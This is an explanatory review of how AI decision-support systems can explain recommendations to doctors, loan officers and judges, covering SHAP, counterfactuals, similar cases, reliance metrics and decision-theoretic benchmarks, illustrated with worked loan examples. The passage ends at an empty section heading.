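# Usable and useful explanations for people who make high-stakes decisions with AI advice

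## What can an AI system show a decision-maker besides its recommendation?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or a proposed action for one case and leaves the decision to them. Doctors, loan officers, judges and child welfare workers use such systems. Most of them know their own field well but have no training in machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer derives a predictive rule, called a model, from records of past cases. The decision-maker is the person who sees the system's output and makes the final decision. The recommendation is the system's output for the case at hand, whether a score, a predicted class or a proposed action. A model computes the recommendation from features, which are single items of input such as a patient's age or the number of late payments on a credit file. An explanation is information that accompanies the recommendation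 and is about why the system gave it.

Deciding what to show besides a recommendation became more pressing as models became harder to understand. A scoring sheet that deducts points for each late payment needs no separate explanation. Deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict better, but *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) observed that even experts cannot explain how these models reach their outputs. The models were also moving into hospitals, banks and courts, where a person stayed in charge because full automation raised safety, ethical and legal objections. New regulations called for "meaningful information" about automated decisions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in the field, reports that many researchers were also drawn to the subject by an article from the news organization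 ProPublica on bias in the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending.

### The prediction and the decision

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray sees the image, a line or two from the referring doctor and perhaps an earlier film. If her worklist is long, she may spend a few minutes or less on a routine film. The model gives her the probability that the image contains a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung, but she has to decide what to write in the report, whether to ask for another scan and whether to phone the ward. A small collapsed lung may need an urgent call for one patient and no action for another, whose surgeon expected it.

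A loan officer reviewing an application for a home equity line of credit (a loan secured by the applicant's house) has a credit report and proof of income, and usually has days rather than minutes for the review. The tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, uses real applications of this kind for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. Its models predict whether the applicant will fall at least 90 days behind on payments at any point in 24 months. The bank must decide whether to lend and, if so, how much.

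An American judge setting bail reads the charge and the defendant's record, hears the lawyers, and in a busy court may have only minutes for each person. Lai and colleagues found that studies of such decisions differ in what they predict, with some using rearrest within two years, some rearrest for a violent crime, and some a missed court date. The judge has a different question to settle, which is whether to release the defendant, release them on conditions or detain them. She must weigh the risk against the liberty of someone who has not yet been convicted. A high probability of a missed court date might justify a telephone reminder but not detention.

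*Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) distinguishes the prediction from the decision in each application Zytek worked on. In child welfare screening, the decision is whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. The model gives a score from 1 to 20 for the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years if the agency investigates. Zytek calls such an output a proxy because it is relevant to the decision but doesn't recommend an action. An explanation accounts only for the prediction, so a screener who learns exactly why a child scored 18 still has to work out whether an investigation would help.

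### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Hind and colleagues name four groups with an interest in explanations. They say decision-makers want reasons to be confident in a recommendation and perhaps some insight that will improve later decisions. People affected by the decision, such as patients and loan applicants, want to know whether they were treated fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Regulators want assurance about the whole process, including the data behind the model. Builders want to find and fix faults. They can handle a good deal of technical detail, whereas decision-makers need explanations in the vocabulary of their own field and have less patience for complexity.

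Raising confidence is a questionable goal for an explanation, though. A loan officer who gets a wrong recommendation is better off with less confidence in it, so an explanation that only reassures him could do harm.

Needs also differ within a group. In the Colorado county where Zytek studied child welfare screening, screeners had little time to read large files and wanted a way to check that they had not missed something. Their supervisors, who sit in on decisions too, also wanted to see the model's broader logic. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard terms for this difference. An explanation of a single prediction is local, and an explanation of the entire model's behavior is global.

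Some models are short enough to serve as their own global explanation. The tutorial derives one from the home equity data that uses only two features, the external risk estimate (a summary credit rating on which higher is better) and the number of accounts the applicant has kept in good order. It predicts trouble for applicants with 17 or fewer such accounts if their rating is 75 or lower, and for applicants with more than 17 if their rating is 72 or lower. A loan officer could compare the whole model with her own experience in a minute or two.

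### One loan application, explained several ways

The home equity data come from FICO, a credit-scoring company, which released them for a 2018 contest on explainable machine learning. They cover 10,459 applications with 23 features each, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). Arya and colleagues use them in a demonstration about an applicant they call Robert. Most of his credit file looks good. His external risk estimate is 78, above the average of 72, none of his accounts has ever been overdue, and his card balances are 21% of his limits. But a lender made an inquiry on his file less than a month ago, and the model predicts he will default.

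The most familiar way to explain a prediction is to give feature contributions, the amounts by which each feature raised or lowered the output in this one case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method for computing them. SHAP starts from a base value, the output expected when none of the features is known, and divides the difference between the actual output and that base among the features, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference. For a linear model with independent features, each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value in this case and its average value.

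The toy model in this example outputs the percentage chance that an applicant repays on time, and it recommends approval at 50 or above. Its base value is 48, the percentage of good payers in the FICO data according to Kurzelewski and Radzikowski's *Heloc credits*. The weights are made up, as are the averages in the second and third rows.

| Feature | Robert | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
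|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 78 | 72 | +1 | +6 |
| Card balances as % of limit | 21 | 35 | −0.5 | +7 |
| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 4 | +5 | −20 |

The sum is 48 + 6 + 7 − 20 = 41, so the toy model recommends refusal. The loan officer can see that one recent inquiry outweighs everything in Robert's favor.

Few real models are this tidy. Suppose a model deducts 10 points only when an application shows both a recent inquiry and high card balances, and the typical applicant shows neither. Bring in the inquiry first and it appears to cost nothing, while the balances then cost 10 points. Reverse the order and the blame moves to the inquiry. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which here gives each feature −5. In general, the contribution of feature *i* is

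$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the full set of features, *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the expected output when only the values in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method meets three conditions at once: the contributions sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it more. With 23 features there are more than eight million groups to evaluate, so in practice software estimates the values, for instance by sampling combinations of features or by a weighted regression, two of the strategies that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*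 (2022) reviews.

The guarantee covers the arithmetic but has little bearing on whether the features deserve separate credit. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski found that the external risk estimate was about nine times as important as the next feature in their loan model, yet they could reconstruct it from the other features with an average error of 5.5%. They dropped it because they judged that it gave applicants no usable advice. A loan officer might object to it too, since "good credit rating: +6" only points to another score.

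A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the application that would have changed the output. Robert is 9 points short in the toy model. If his last inquiry had been two months old, the third contribution would have been −10 and his total 51. Cutting his card balances from 21% to 3% of the limit would also have been enough, bringing his total to exactly 50. Several counterfactuals usually exist, and software has to search for them and choose which to display. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), which works with the same FICO data, lists three purposes for them: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change. Those are an applicant's purposes, but counterfactuals can also help a loan officer. In one of the paper's examples, the application's only problem was a missing risk estimate, because the credit bureau had no record of the person. An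 officer who sees that knows to look for other evidence.

A feature's contribution to an output is a poor guide to how the output would change if the feature were different. When Kurzelewski and Radzikowski altered the feature with the largest contribution, within a reasonable range, the output sometimes did not change. Changing one feature can also change others. For example, an applicant who takes out a new loan to improve his payment record also adds a credit inquiry to his file.

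For loan officers, Arya and colleagues chose a different kind of explanation, similar past cases. A common way to find them is to pick the past applications whose features lie nearest to the new one. Their own tool, ProtoDash, selects a few representative cases and gives each a weight. For Robert it returned three people, and part of what the loan officer sees is this:

| | Robert | James | Danielle | Franklin |
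|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | not yet known | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted |
| Similarity to Robert (0 to 1) | | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| External risk estimate | 78 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Card balances as % of limit | 21 | 17 | 16 | 85 |
| Months since last inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the demonstration, the loan officer notices that all four applicants had an inquiry within the past month and turns Robert down for the time being. This seems hasty. According to the tutorial, ProtoDash looks for cases with the same class label as the applicant, so the other three were certain to be defaulters, and their defaults are no additional evidence that Robert will default. Danielle and Franklin hardly resemble him on the tool's measure. The two-feature model described earlier would class James, Danielle and Franklin as bad risks and Robert as a good one, since his rating of 78 clears both thresholds.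 Seeing a few similar applicants who repaid would have helped the officer make a better decision.

When the input is an image rather than a table of numbers like a credit file, the counterpart of a feature contribution is a heat map, which colors the regions that most affected the output. Some methods calculate how far the output would shift with a tiny change in each pixel. Others trace the output back through the network layer by layer. LIME, another widely used method, blanks out patches of the image, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. If Robert's bank used a model to value his house from photographs, the map might highlight the roof. A radiologist would see a colored patch over part of a lung, which shows where to look but not what about that area affected the output. Lai and colleagues suggest that such maps can be noisy and confusing, more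 so than highlighted words in a text.

A confidence figure doesn't explain the model's reasons, but it may still help. It is usually the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts. The toy model gives Robert a 41% chance of repaying, so it predicts default with 59% confidence, which is not far from a coin toss. For an applicant with a 5% chance of repaying, it would predict default with 95% confidence, leaving little doubt. The figure is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 59 of every 100 applicants given a 59% chance of default do default. The probabilities from some deep networks are too high.

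Past accuracy is the share of correct predictions on cases not used to build the model. The two-feature model is right for 69.7% of such applicants. A longer but still readable model, a weighted sum of 36 terms, is right for 72.6%, which AI Explainability 360 reports is better than the neural network in its loan officer example. Accuracy therefore does not always require an unreadable model. Either figure should be shown with a baseline. Since 52% of the people in the data defaulted, predicting default for everyone would be right about half the time. Accuracy can also fall if a bank's applicants stop resembling those in the data, and a single percentage does not show how many good payers the model would turn away.

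Finally, a system can give written reasons. Hind and colleagues proposed that experts label each training case with a reason as well as an answer, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt", so that the model learns to predict both. The model can then give only reasons from the experts' list, and the reason it predicts may be wrong. Zytek's system, Explingo, starts from a conventional explanation, such as a set of SHAP contributions. A language model (a program that generates text) turns it into prose, and a second component grades the prose for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. For Robert, the result might be this sentence, which anyone can check against the first table: "His credit rating and low card balances count in his favor, but a credit inquiry within the past month counts heavily against him."

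Language models can also write fluent reasons for almost any answer without basing them on a table. If asked, such a model would justify refusing Robert by citing his recent credit-seeking, and would justify approving him just as sensibly by citing his spotless payment record. Developers once had to choose an explanation method and build a display for it, but generating a paragraph of reasons in the loan officer's own vocabulary now takes almost no work. The paragraph's fluency is not evidence that it describes the computation behind the recommendation.

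## What do "usable" and "useful" mean, and how is each measured?

A system is usable if its intended users can understand it and fit it into the way they already decide. It is useful if it leads to better decisions than they would make without it. A system that isn't usable will rarely be useful, because a tool that nobody can fit into the working day changes no decisions. But a usable system can still make decisions worse. For example, a loan officer can find an explanation clear and like having it on the screen, yet approve more of the wrong applicants than before.

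### Older definitions

The international standard ISO 9241-11, first published in 1998 and revised in 2018, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. Effectiveness is accuracy and completeness in reaching the goal. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort and money used, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets the users' needs and expectations. Whether a system is effective therefore depends on which goal is specified. A system that helps a loan officer finish twenty files a day is effective if her goal is to finish files. If her goal is to lend to people who will repay, effectiveness includes the quality of her decisions, and ISO's "usability" covers most of what "useful" means.

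In *Usability Engineering* (1993), the usability engineer Jakob Nielsen divided usefulness into utility, which is whether the system's functions can in principle do what people need, and usability, which is how well people can use those functions. He broke usability down into ease of learning, efficiency, ease of remembering, few errors and satisfaction. A credit score has utility if it carries information about repayment that the loan officer lacks, and it is usable if she can find it and read it correctly.

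In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Fred Davis tried to explain why people use some software and ignore the rest. He defined perceived usefulness as the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use as the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. Across two studies with 152 users and four programs, usefulness ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with expected future use, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease of use. People will apparently tolerate an awkward program if they think it helps them. But Davis measured beliefs, and users reported their own usage, so his results can't show whether anyone's work improved. Usefulness ratings in studies of AI advice have the same limit.

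### One word for both ideas

Zytek's 2025 definition combines what Nielsen had separated. Under this definition, a model, its outputs or the tool that displays them are usable if people incorporate them into their decisions and if they have a measurable, positive impact on the outcome. A display is therefore not usable if screeners ignore it, or if they consult it every day without any effect on the outcome.

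Zytek prefers this goal to explainability because some people need no explanation. Her example is a public relations employee who uses a model to pick out very positive and very negative posts about the company. The employee can read a short post and see at once what makes it positive, so an explanation would add nothing.

Under Zytek's definition, nobody can call a tool usable just because its screen is pleasant. But the definition doesn't distinguish between different causes of failure. Suppose a bank installs a system and its losses don't fall. The officers may never have looked at the score, or they may have understood it perfectly and made bad loans by following it. A better display might fix the first problem, while the second calls for a better model or a better way of catching its errors. Under Zytek's definition, the tool is unusable in both cases. The definition is also hard to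 apply during design, when designers need it most, because a tool can't be called usable until its outcomes are known.

Zytek treats "usefulness" as one part of usability and defines it as whether the model's outputs provide helpful information. This is close to Nielsen's "utility".

### Decisions whose outcomes take years

Zytek distinguishes two types of decision. Type 1 decisions, such as short-term stock trading and video recommendation, have simple outcomes that appear quickly, and a single mistake does little harm. Type 2 decisions include diagnoses, bank loans, legal decisions and child abuse investigations. Their outcomes take a long time to appear and are hard to assess even then, and one mistake can be very harmful.

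One of her illustrations is an estate agent who uses a model that predicts the sale price of a house to help a family decide how much to bid. Whether the bid was good depends partly on how the family feels about the house much later. The agent's commission and the buyers' ratings of the agent are available sooner, but they are poor substitutes. The commission, for example, usually goes up if the family overpays.

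Usefulness is hardest to measure in high-stakes decisions, and loans are another example. A bank that wants to know whether borrowers fall behind on payments within 24 months has to wait 24 months, and by then interest rates, the job market and its own lending rules may have changed. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Measuring it can also raise ethical objections. When Zytek's team considered giving its child welfare tool to only half the screeners, supervisors worried about withholding information that might be valuable. The tool then stalled because deploying it required someone to commit to maintaining it. Zytek acknowledges that, as a result, her thesis contains no evaluation of a tool in live use. By her own definition, she has not yet shown that any of her tools is usable.

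Randomized trials of AI advice are harder to interpret than drug trials. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that the doctor gets the advice while the researchers measure the patient's health. If patients do no better, the advice may be worthless, or doctors may have ignored it because of how it was presented.

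People also change as they get used to a system. Some start accepting its advice without checking it, some stop noticing its alerts, and some learn when to believe it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore split the overall effect at any point in time into two parts. The immediate effect is the effect of receiving advice for the first time, and the habituation effect is the difference made by having received it all along. If advice prevents four bad loans in every hundred at first, but habituation brings back three, the lasting gain is one, while a one-day trial would measure a gain close to four. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. This comparison would show whether loan officers had forgotten how to judge a file alone. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed dealt with changes of this kind.

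### Ratings and tests of understanding

Most researchers measure something quicker to assess than outcomes. The easiest method is to ask people whether they find the system helpful, trust it and would use it. The answers have some value, since a doctor who finds a display irritating will probably stop opening it. But when Zytek asked decision-makers for open-ended opinions of a proposed screen, they usually gave a generic yes. She thinks this is because people see no reason to turn down information they can ignore, find it hard to imagine using information they have never had, and are too busy to develop a proper critique. She recommends watching them carry out a task with the tool instead.

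Trust ratings also don't measure reliance, which is a behavior rather than an attitude. Lai and colleagues note that workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance. For example, a judge with forty cases to hear before lunch may follow a score she distrusts.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found a difference in reliance that did not show up in trust ratings. The analysis covered 52 people recruited online, who diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They worked first alone and then with recommendations from a model that was right in 28 of the 40 cases. One group was told that the disease was life-threatening and was offered a £4.50 bonus for accurate work. The other was told that it was mild and was offered £1.50. With the model's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each picture, yet they were wrong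 more often in the cases where the model was wrong. The median trust rating was 3.38 in both groups. The experiment was small. Both groups also gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear how much more serious it felt to the high-stakes group.

Testing what people understand is more objective than asking for ratings. In forward simulation, the researcher shows a new case and asks the participant to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant says what change would produce a different output. These tests are better than asking "Do you understand the model?" because people often believe they understand a model better than they do, as Lai and colleagues report.

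However, predicting the model is a different skill from judging the applicant. In the toy model that turned Robert down, an inquiry within the past month lowered an applicant's score by 20 points. An officer who learned this could predict many of the model's refusals without knowing whether they were right.

By 2020 there was direct evidence that this gap matters. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues used questions about the nutritional content of meals in photographs. Some participants did a proxy task, an easier stand-in for the real one, in which they predicted what the AI would say. Others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one. Ratings of trust and preference also did not predict how well people performed, even when both came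 from the same decision task. Judging photographs of food is very different from making medical or lending decisions, so the study doesn't prove that ratings always mislead. But it does mean that anyone who offers ratings as evidence of better decisions has to show that higher ratings go with better decisions.

### Agreement, accuracy and a hundred loans

Behavior is better evidence than opinion, but it matters which behavior is measured. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. Eight reported agreement, the share of final decisions that matched the AI's advice, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the advice.

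These measures can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, a loan officer and an AI system each judge the same 100 applications, and the bank later learns which judgments were right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 60 | 10 |
| Officer wrong | 20 | 10 |

Alone, the officer gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Each judgment is either "will repay" or "won't repay", so they agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. They disagree on the other 30 cases, where the AI is right on 20 and the officer on 10.

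Three hypothetical officers start with these same first opinions and then see the AI's advice. Ann always follows it. Beth is good at telling who is right, and chooses correctly in 16 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right and in 8 of the 10 where only her first opinion is right. Carl chooses correctly half the time.

| | Ann | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are right | 80 | 84 | 75 |
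| Final decisions that match the AI | 100 | 88 | 85 |
| Disagreements in which the officer follows the AI (of 30) | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| AI right, officer switches to it (of 20) | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Officer right, officer holds firm (of 10) | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Someone choosing between the two opinions can get at most 90 cases right, because both opinions are wrong in the other ten. Beth makes the best decisions, but Ann agrees with the AI most. Ann may well also report the most trust, since Beth has caught eight of the AI's mistakes and has reason to be wary. A bank that chose its design by agreement or trust ratings would choose the one that led more people to decide as Ann does.

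Carl gets 75 right with the AI and 70 without it, so a study that compared only these two scores would show an improvement. But the AI alone gets 80 right, so the bank would do better to follow it every time. Complementary performance requires the person and the AI together to beat whichever of them is better alone. Only Beth meets this standard, because she gets more than 80 right with the AI.

Accuracy has a weakness too, because it treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the AI recommends refusal and the officer would lend. A bad loan costs the bank $10,000, and turning away a good payer costs it $2,000. Apart from the ten cases that everyone gets wrong, Ann turns away ten good payers, which costs $20,000. Beth turns away two good payers and makes four bad loans, so she is more accurate than Ann, but her mistakes cost $44,000, more than twice as much.

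### Scoring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers measure this reliance in three ways.

Ten of the 22 studies took what is called the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the AI's advice. It counts following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. By this measure, Beth overrelies in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. That seems to overstate her reliance on the AI, because in ten of those 12 cases she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

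Another ten studies looked only at cases where the person's first opinion differed from the AI's and one of the two was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they are right. Beth scores 80% on both and Carl 50% on both. Ann scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, which shows that she switches to the AI's answer every time. The remaining two studies assessed whether the AI's influence on each decision was beneficial or harmful.

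The two relative measures are the most informative, but they require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Radiologists and judges don't normally write down an answer first, and making them do so may change the behavior under study, since Lai and colleagues observe that it pushes people to engage more with their own judgment. The participants are a bigger worry, because 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or online workers. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. We may therefore learn little from the scores about professionals using a real system.

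### What an ideal reasoner would do with the same information

Carl does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that he should follow it more. But by the traditional count, he overrelies in 15 cases and underrelies in only 10, which suggests that he should follow it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this apparent contradiction in published experiments. To resolve it, they separated how often a person follows the AI from whether the person follows it in the right cases.

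They start with two reference points. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own opinion, whichever is higher, which is 80 in the loan example. The benchmark is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees the same information as the officer, knows how likely each side is to be right given that information, and follows the likelier one. If the files contained enough clues to settle all 30 disagreements, the ideal reasoner would follow the AI in 20 of them, and the benchmark would be 90.

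Beth follows it in 18. An ideal reasoner limited to 18 would spend them all on cases the AI wins and would score 60 + 18 + 10 = 88. So Beth loses two points by following the AI slightly too seldom, and four more (from 88 down to 84) by following it in the wrong cases. In general,

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

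where *R* is the benchmark, *R*<sub>∅</sub> the baseline, *R<sup>m</sup>* the ideal reasoner's score when held to the person's own rate of following the AI, and *B* the person's actual score. For Beth these come to 0.2 and 0.4. Ann's entire loss comes from following too often. Carl loses five points through his rate of following and ten through his choice of cases.

An officer who followed the AI in exactly 20 disagreements, but picked them at random, would have no reliance loss. She would get about 77 right on average, which is worse than Ann. Getting people to trust a system the right amount is therefore not enough to ensure good decisions.

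The score of 90 is too strict a standard, though, because real credit files don't contain enough information to settle every disagreement. If the best possible score were 86, Beth's four-point gain over the baseline would be two-thirds of the possible gain, instead of two-fifths. The true benchmark is difficult to estimate from an experiment when no two cases are alike. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper bound by assuming that the ideal reasoner could have foreseen every outcome, and checked their conclusions against a lower bound, which they calculated by grouping similar cases.

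Guo and colleagues then reanalyzed three experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from hearing their opinions, so complementary performance was hardly possible, whatever explanation people saw. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People working with it outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly, and most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help people see when the AI tends to be right,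 whereas SHAP and LIME describe how it reached its output.

The third reanalysis used predictions of rearrest by Fogliato and colleagues' participants, who gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. They did better on the probabilities, so a study's conclusion about the same people can depend on which form of answer it uses.

### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same reasoning to explanations. Software computes an explanation from the case's features and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to the outcome, gets no new information from it, and the paper proves that this reasoner's expected score stays the same:

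$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here *X* stands for the features, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation. If the reasoner can see every feature the model uses, the prediction adds nothing either.

Real loan officers are not ideal reasoners, because nobody knows how every combination of credit rating, card balances and recent inquiries relates to default. An explanation can still help an officer by drawing her attention to something in the file that she had missed or misjudged. But it can't supply new evidence about the applicant, so its designer should be able to say what people currently miss or misjudge in the file.

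Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring an explanation's value in three steps. The theoretic value is how much better an ideal reasoner would do with the case information than with only the overall odds. If it is small, no explanation can make much difference. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't yet capture. The behavioral value is the change in decisions when people receive the explanation, which only an experiment can measure. Taking the steps in this order could save a good deal of effort, since the first needs no participants.

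The demonstration of the first step uses hospital records and chest X-rays to decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using the case information added about 0.12 to the score, roughly a quarter of the score from knowing only the overall odds, so there was room for an explanation to help. Similar past cases carried more information about the disease than SHAP or LIME did, though all three types of explanation carried far less than the full record.

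These figures depend on the scores. If every patient who has no biopsy scores 0.5, missing a disease counts as no worse than correctly sparing a healthy person the procedure, which few doctors would accept. The 0.5 was only for demonstration, but a hospital that wanted to use the method would have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it could measure the value of any explanation.

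## How can an explanation connect with what the decision-maker already knows?

An explanation adds no evidence about a loan applicant, so it can improve the loan officer's decision only if she can combine it with something she already knows. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) works out what she must know for this to happen. It distinguishes the task's true rule, which connects an applicant's features to whether he repays, from the rule the model has learned. The model is wrong when the two rules give different answers.

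### Why the model's rule is not enough

Call the true rule *f* and the model's rule *g*. For an applicant with features *x*, the model's error is

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The officer sees the model's recommendation, *g(x)*, but wants to know *f(x)*, whether the applicant will actually repay. Because the answer is either yes or no, she could work it out if she knew whether the model had made an error. If the recommendation is "won't repay" and she is sure it is wrong, she can conclude that the applicant will repay.

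Chen, Feng and colleagues proved that an explanation built only from *g* can't improve the officer's understanding of *f* beyond what the recommendation tells her, unless she has some knowledge of her own. When she learns that a recent credit inquiry took 20 points off Robert's score, she learns something about *g*. To judge whether 20 points is too many, she needs some idea of how inquiries relate to default. Without it, she can do no better than follow the recommendation, even with the explanation, so complementary performance is impossible. Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts newspaper articles by topic but understands no human language. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates the word with sports, but can't tell whether it should.

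The proof assumes that the recommendation is only a yes or no. A confidence figure also comes from the model alone, but even the alien could use it to see which recommendations are less reliable. The alien would still do best to follow those recommendations, since 59% confidence is better than chance.

Explanations can help only people who, like most doctors and loan officers, know something relevant but would not have applied it without a prompt. They don't help an ideal reasoner, who already applies everything they know, or someone who has no relevant knowledge to apply.

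### Which features matter, and how they act

Chen, Feng and colleagues use "intuition" for any knowledge or belief about the task, whether or not it is true. Intuition about relevance concerns which features should count. A judge may know, for example, that race should not affect a prediction of reoffending. Intuition about mechanism concerns how a feature affects the outcome, such as whether more education makes reoffending more or less likely.

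A well-known example of a faulty mechanism comes from a project to predict pneumonia deaths, which the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on. One of the project's models consisted of readable rules, and one rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. A doctor would agree that asthma is relevant but would expect it to raise the risk.

The rule was true of the hospital records. Caruana (2017) explained that asthmatics tended to seek care sooner, and that doctors considered them very high risk and often put them in intensive care. This treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. But the hospital planned to treat low-risk patients as outpatients, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Asthmatics might then have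 lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed this problem, because the model predicted deaths under the usual care and the doctors needed to know who would survive at home. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that histories of chest pain and heart disease also lower the predicted risk. Caruana considers such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. He also suspects that the project's neural network had learned the asthma pattern in a form nobody could have read. The team rejected that network as too risky, although it was their most accurate model.

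The people who caught the problem were building the model and had time to study its rules. A doctor on a busy ward would see "asthma: lowers risk" for one patient, listed among many other features, and might not question it.

An invented loan application shows how the same two intuitions could work in a single case. Maria scores 40, ten points short of approval, and the display shows that irregular income lowered her score by 15 points. The loan officer sees in the file that Maria runs a café in a beach resort and earns nearly all her money between May and September. The officer's intuition about relevance is that a year's total income matters more than monthly swings for such a business. Her intuition about mechanism is that a sudden drop in income usually signals trouble because work has run out, but Maria's income drops every winter and recovers every spring. If the officer had seen only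 the score, she might have assumed that the model had found a problem she had missed. Because the display shows that the deduction was for irregular income, she can discount most of it. But if resort cafés often fail, her intuitions would lead her to overrule a correct recommendation.

Explanations might also teach people something new. In research on fake hotel reviews, the explanations highlighted the word "Chicago" as strong evidence that a review was fake, which made little sense to readers. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city because they can't describe the street. A reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews in general. But highlighting a word doesn't explain why it matters, and a reader who guesses wrong may learn something false.

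Chen, Feng and colleagues tested part of their account with 242 people recruited online, who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and a level of education. An invented model gave a prediction and highlighted one of the two features as more important. For 106 participants, the researchers relabeled the features "A" and "B", so they couldn't use most of what they knew about income. These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

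Seventy of the people who saw the real labels believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model predicted a high income for someone young with a master's degree, or a low one for someone older who had left school early, they agreed 91% of the time if it highlighted education and 84% of the time if it highlighted age. The highlighting must have caused this small difference, since nothing else changed. When the prediction contradicted what education would suggest, agreement fell to 25% or less, so these people seem to have judged the model mainly by whether it gave the answer they expected. The experiment measured only agreement, so we can't tell from it whether intuition made anyone more accurate.

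### Facts the model never saw

Sometimes the decision-maker knows a fact that is missing from the model's data. In Maria's case, by contrast, the data included the income figures, but the model interpreted them incorrectly. A missing fact is new evidence, so it could help even an ideal reasoner.

Suppose the officer learns that Robert's employer has just given him a permanent contract. The toy model gives Robert a 41% chance of repaying, so the odds are 41 to 59. Suppose also that, among applicants with his score, those who repay are twice as likely to have just received a permanent contract as those who default. The odds then become 82 to 59, a 58% chance of repaying, so the recommendation should change from refusal to approval.

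This calculation is right only if the model has not already taken the contract into account. If it has, the officer would be counting the contract twice. To avoid this mistake, she needs only a list of the features the model uses, not their contributions to the prediction. Such a list is easy to provide and understand. But it doesn't show how much weight to give the missing fact, and officers rarely have a figure like "twice as likely".

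### What people said as they decided

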